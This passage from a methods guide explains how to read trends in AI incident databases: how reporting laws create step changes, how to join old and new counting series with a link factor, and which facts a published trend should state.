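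An analyst can recognize such a step because it begins when the law takes effect, in one region and for one group of harms. Entries for other harms in B grew 1.2-fold, so the law seems to have multiplied entries for covered harms by about 6.7 (8 / 1.2). This estimate may combine a change in recording with a change in the harms themselves, since companies facing a new duty may also become more careful. A survey of users in B, run the same way before and after the law, would help separate the two effects.

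Public databases may show no step. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the AIID's editors won't see most of them. The count will barely change if editors enter a state's yearly summary as one incident, as AIM did with the Observatory's announcement of more than 300 incidents, but it could rise sharply if they enter every incident in the summary.

### Joining an old series to a new one

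According to BTO's *Breeding Bird Survey*, the survey replaced the Common Birds Census, which had monitored birds since 1962 by the more laborious method of mapping their territories. The two surveys ran side by side from 1994 to 2000, and BTO's *About the Breeding Bird Survey* says their trends can be combined into one that starts in the 1960s.

The simplest way to join two series of counts is to calculate a link factor from the period when both methods were running:

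*k* = new method's count / old method's count

The analyst then multiplies the older counts by *k*. Suppose an old method found 100, 120 and 150 incidents in years 1 to 3, and a new one found 300 in year 3 and 330 in year 4. Switching methods without an overlap would make incidents appear to rise by 120% in year 4, from 150 to 330. With the overlap, *k* is 2 and the joined series is 200, 240, 300 and 330, so the rise in year 4 is 10%.

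The link factor *k* has its own error, which carries over to every count before the join. If the two counts in year 3 are independent, the 95% interval for *k* from chance alone is about 1.6 to 2.4. With a tenth as many incidents, it would be about 1.1 to 3.7.

A single *k* can also distort the trend if the new method improves coverage more in some places than in others. Suppose the counts above came from two regions.

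| | Old method, year 1 | Old method, year 3 | New method, year 3 | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 90 | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Region B | 10 | 50 | 190 | 3.8 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 300 | 2.0 |

The overall *k* gives an estimate of 200 incidents for year 1, so incidents rose by 50% in two years. Linking each region separately gives 90 × 1.1 + 10 × 3.8 = 137 incidents, so the rise is 119%. The second figure is better if each region's *k* would have been the same in year 1, but it relies on only ten entries to estimate B's incidents that year.

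A link factor cannot supply data for places that the old method never covered. The new bird survey covers the UK more evenly than the old census did, but the early part of the joined trend still describes the places where the census had volunteers.

Unlike ecologists, who cannot recount the birds of 1980, AI analysts may be able to recount incidents from past years. AIM's team could run its current models on a random sample of articles from 2022, if the archive still has them. The sample would have to include articles that the old classifier rejected. When a new reporting law takes effect, analysts should keep the old news search running for at least another year and exclude official reports from its results.

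### What a published trend should state

Analysts can use the ROBITT questions to judge whether their records can support a trend. Readers of the trend need fewer facts. The table lists them for an invented report on voice-cloning scams in Britain and Brazil.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Scams with a financial loss in which the victim or police say the caller cloned a voice; one entry per case; same rule in both years |
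| Sources | 20 newspapers in each country, searched with the same 12 terms |
| Effort by period and region | Analysts read every result: 3,100 articles in 2027 and 3,900 in 2028 for Britain, 1,200 and 1,300 for Brazil |
| Date basis | Date of the scam; each year counted six months after it ended |
| Denominator | Number of adults, because nobody knows how many scams criminals attempted |
| Sensitivity checks | Entries rose 30% overall, 34% in Britain alone, 22% in Brazil alone, and 12% relative to other phone fraud in the same newspapers |

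A headline would probably give only the 30%. The last row shows that Britain and Brazil both contributed to the rise, but more than half of it disappears if the newspapers' coverage of other phone fraud is a fair measure of their interest in the subject.
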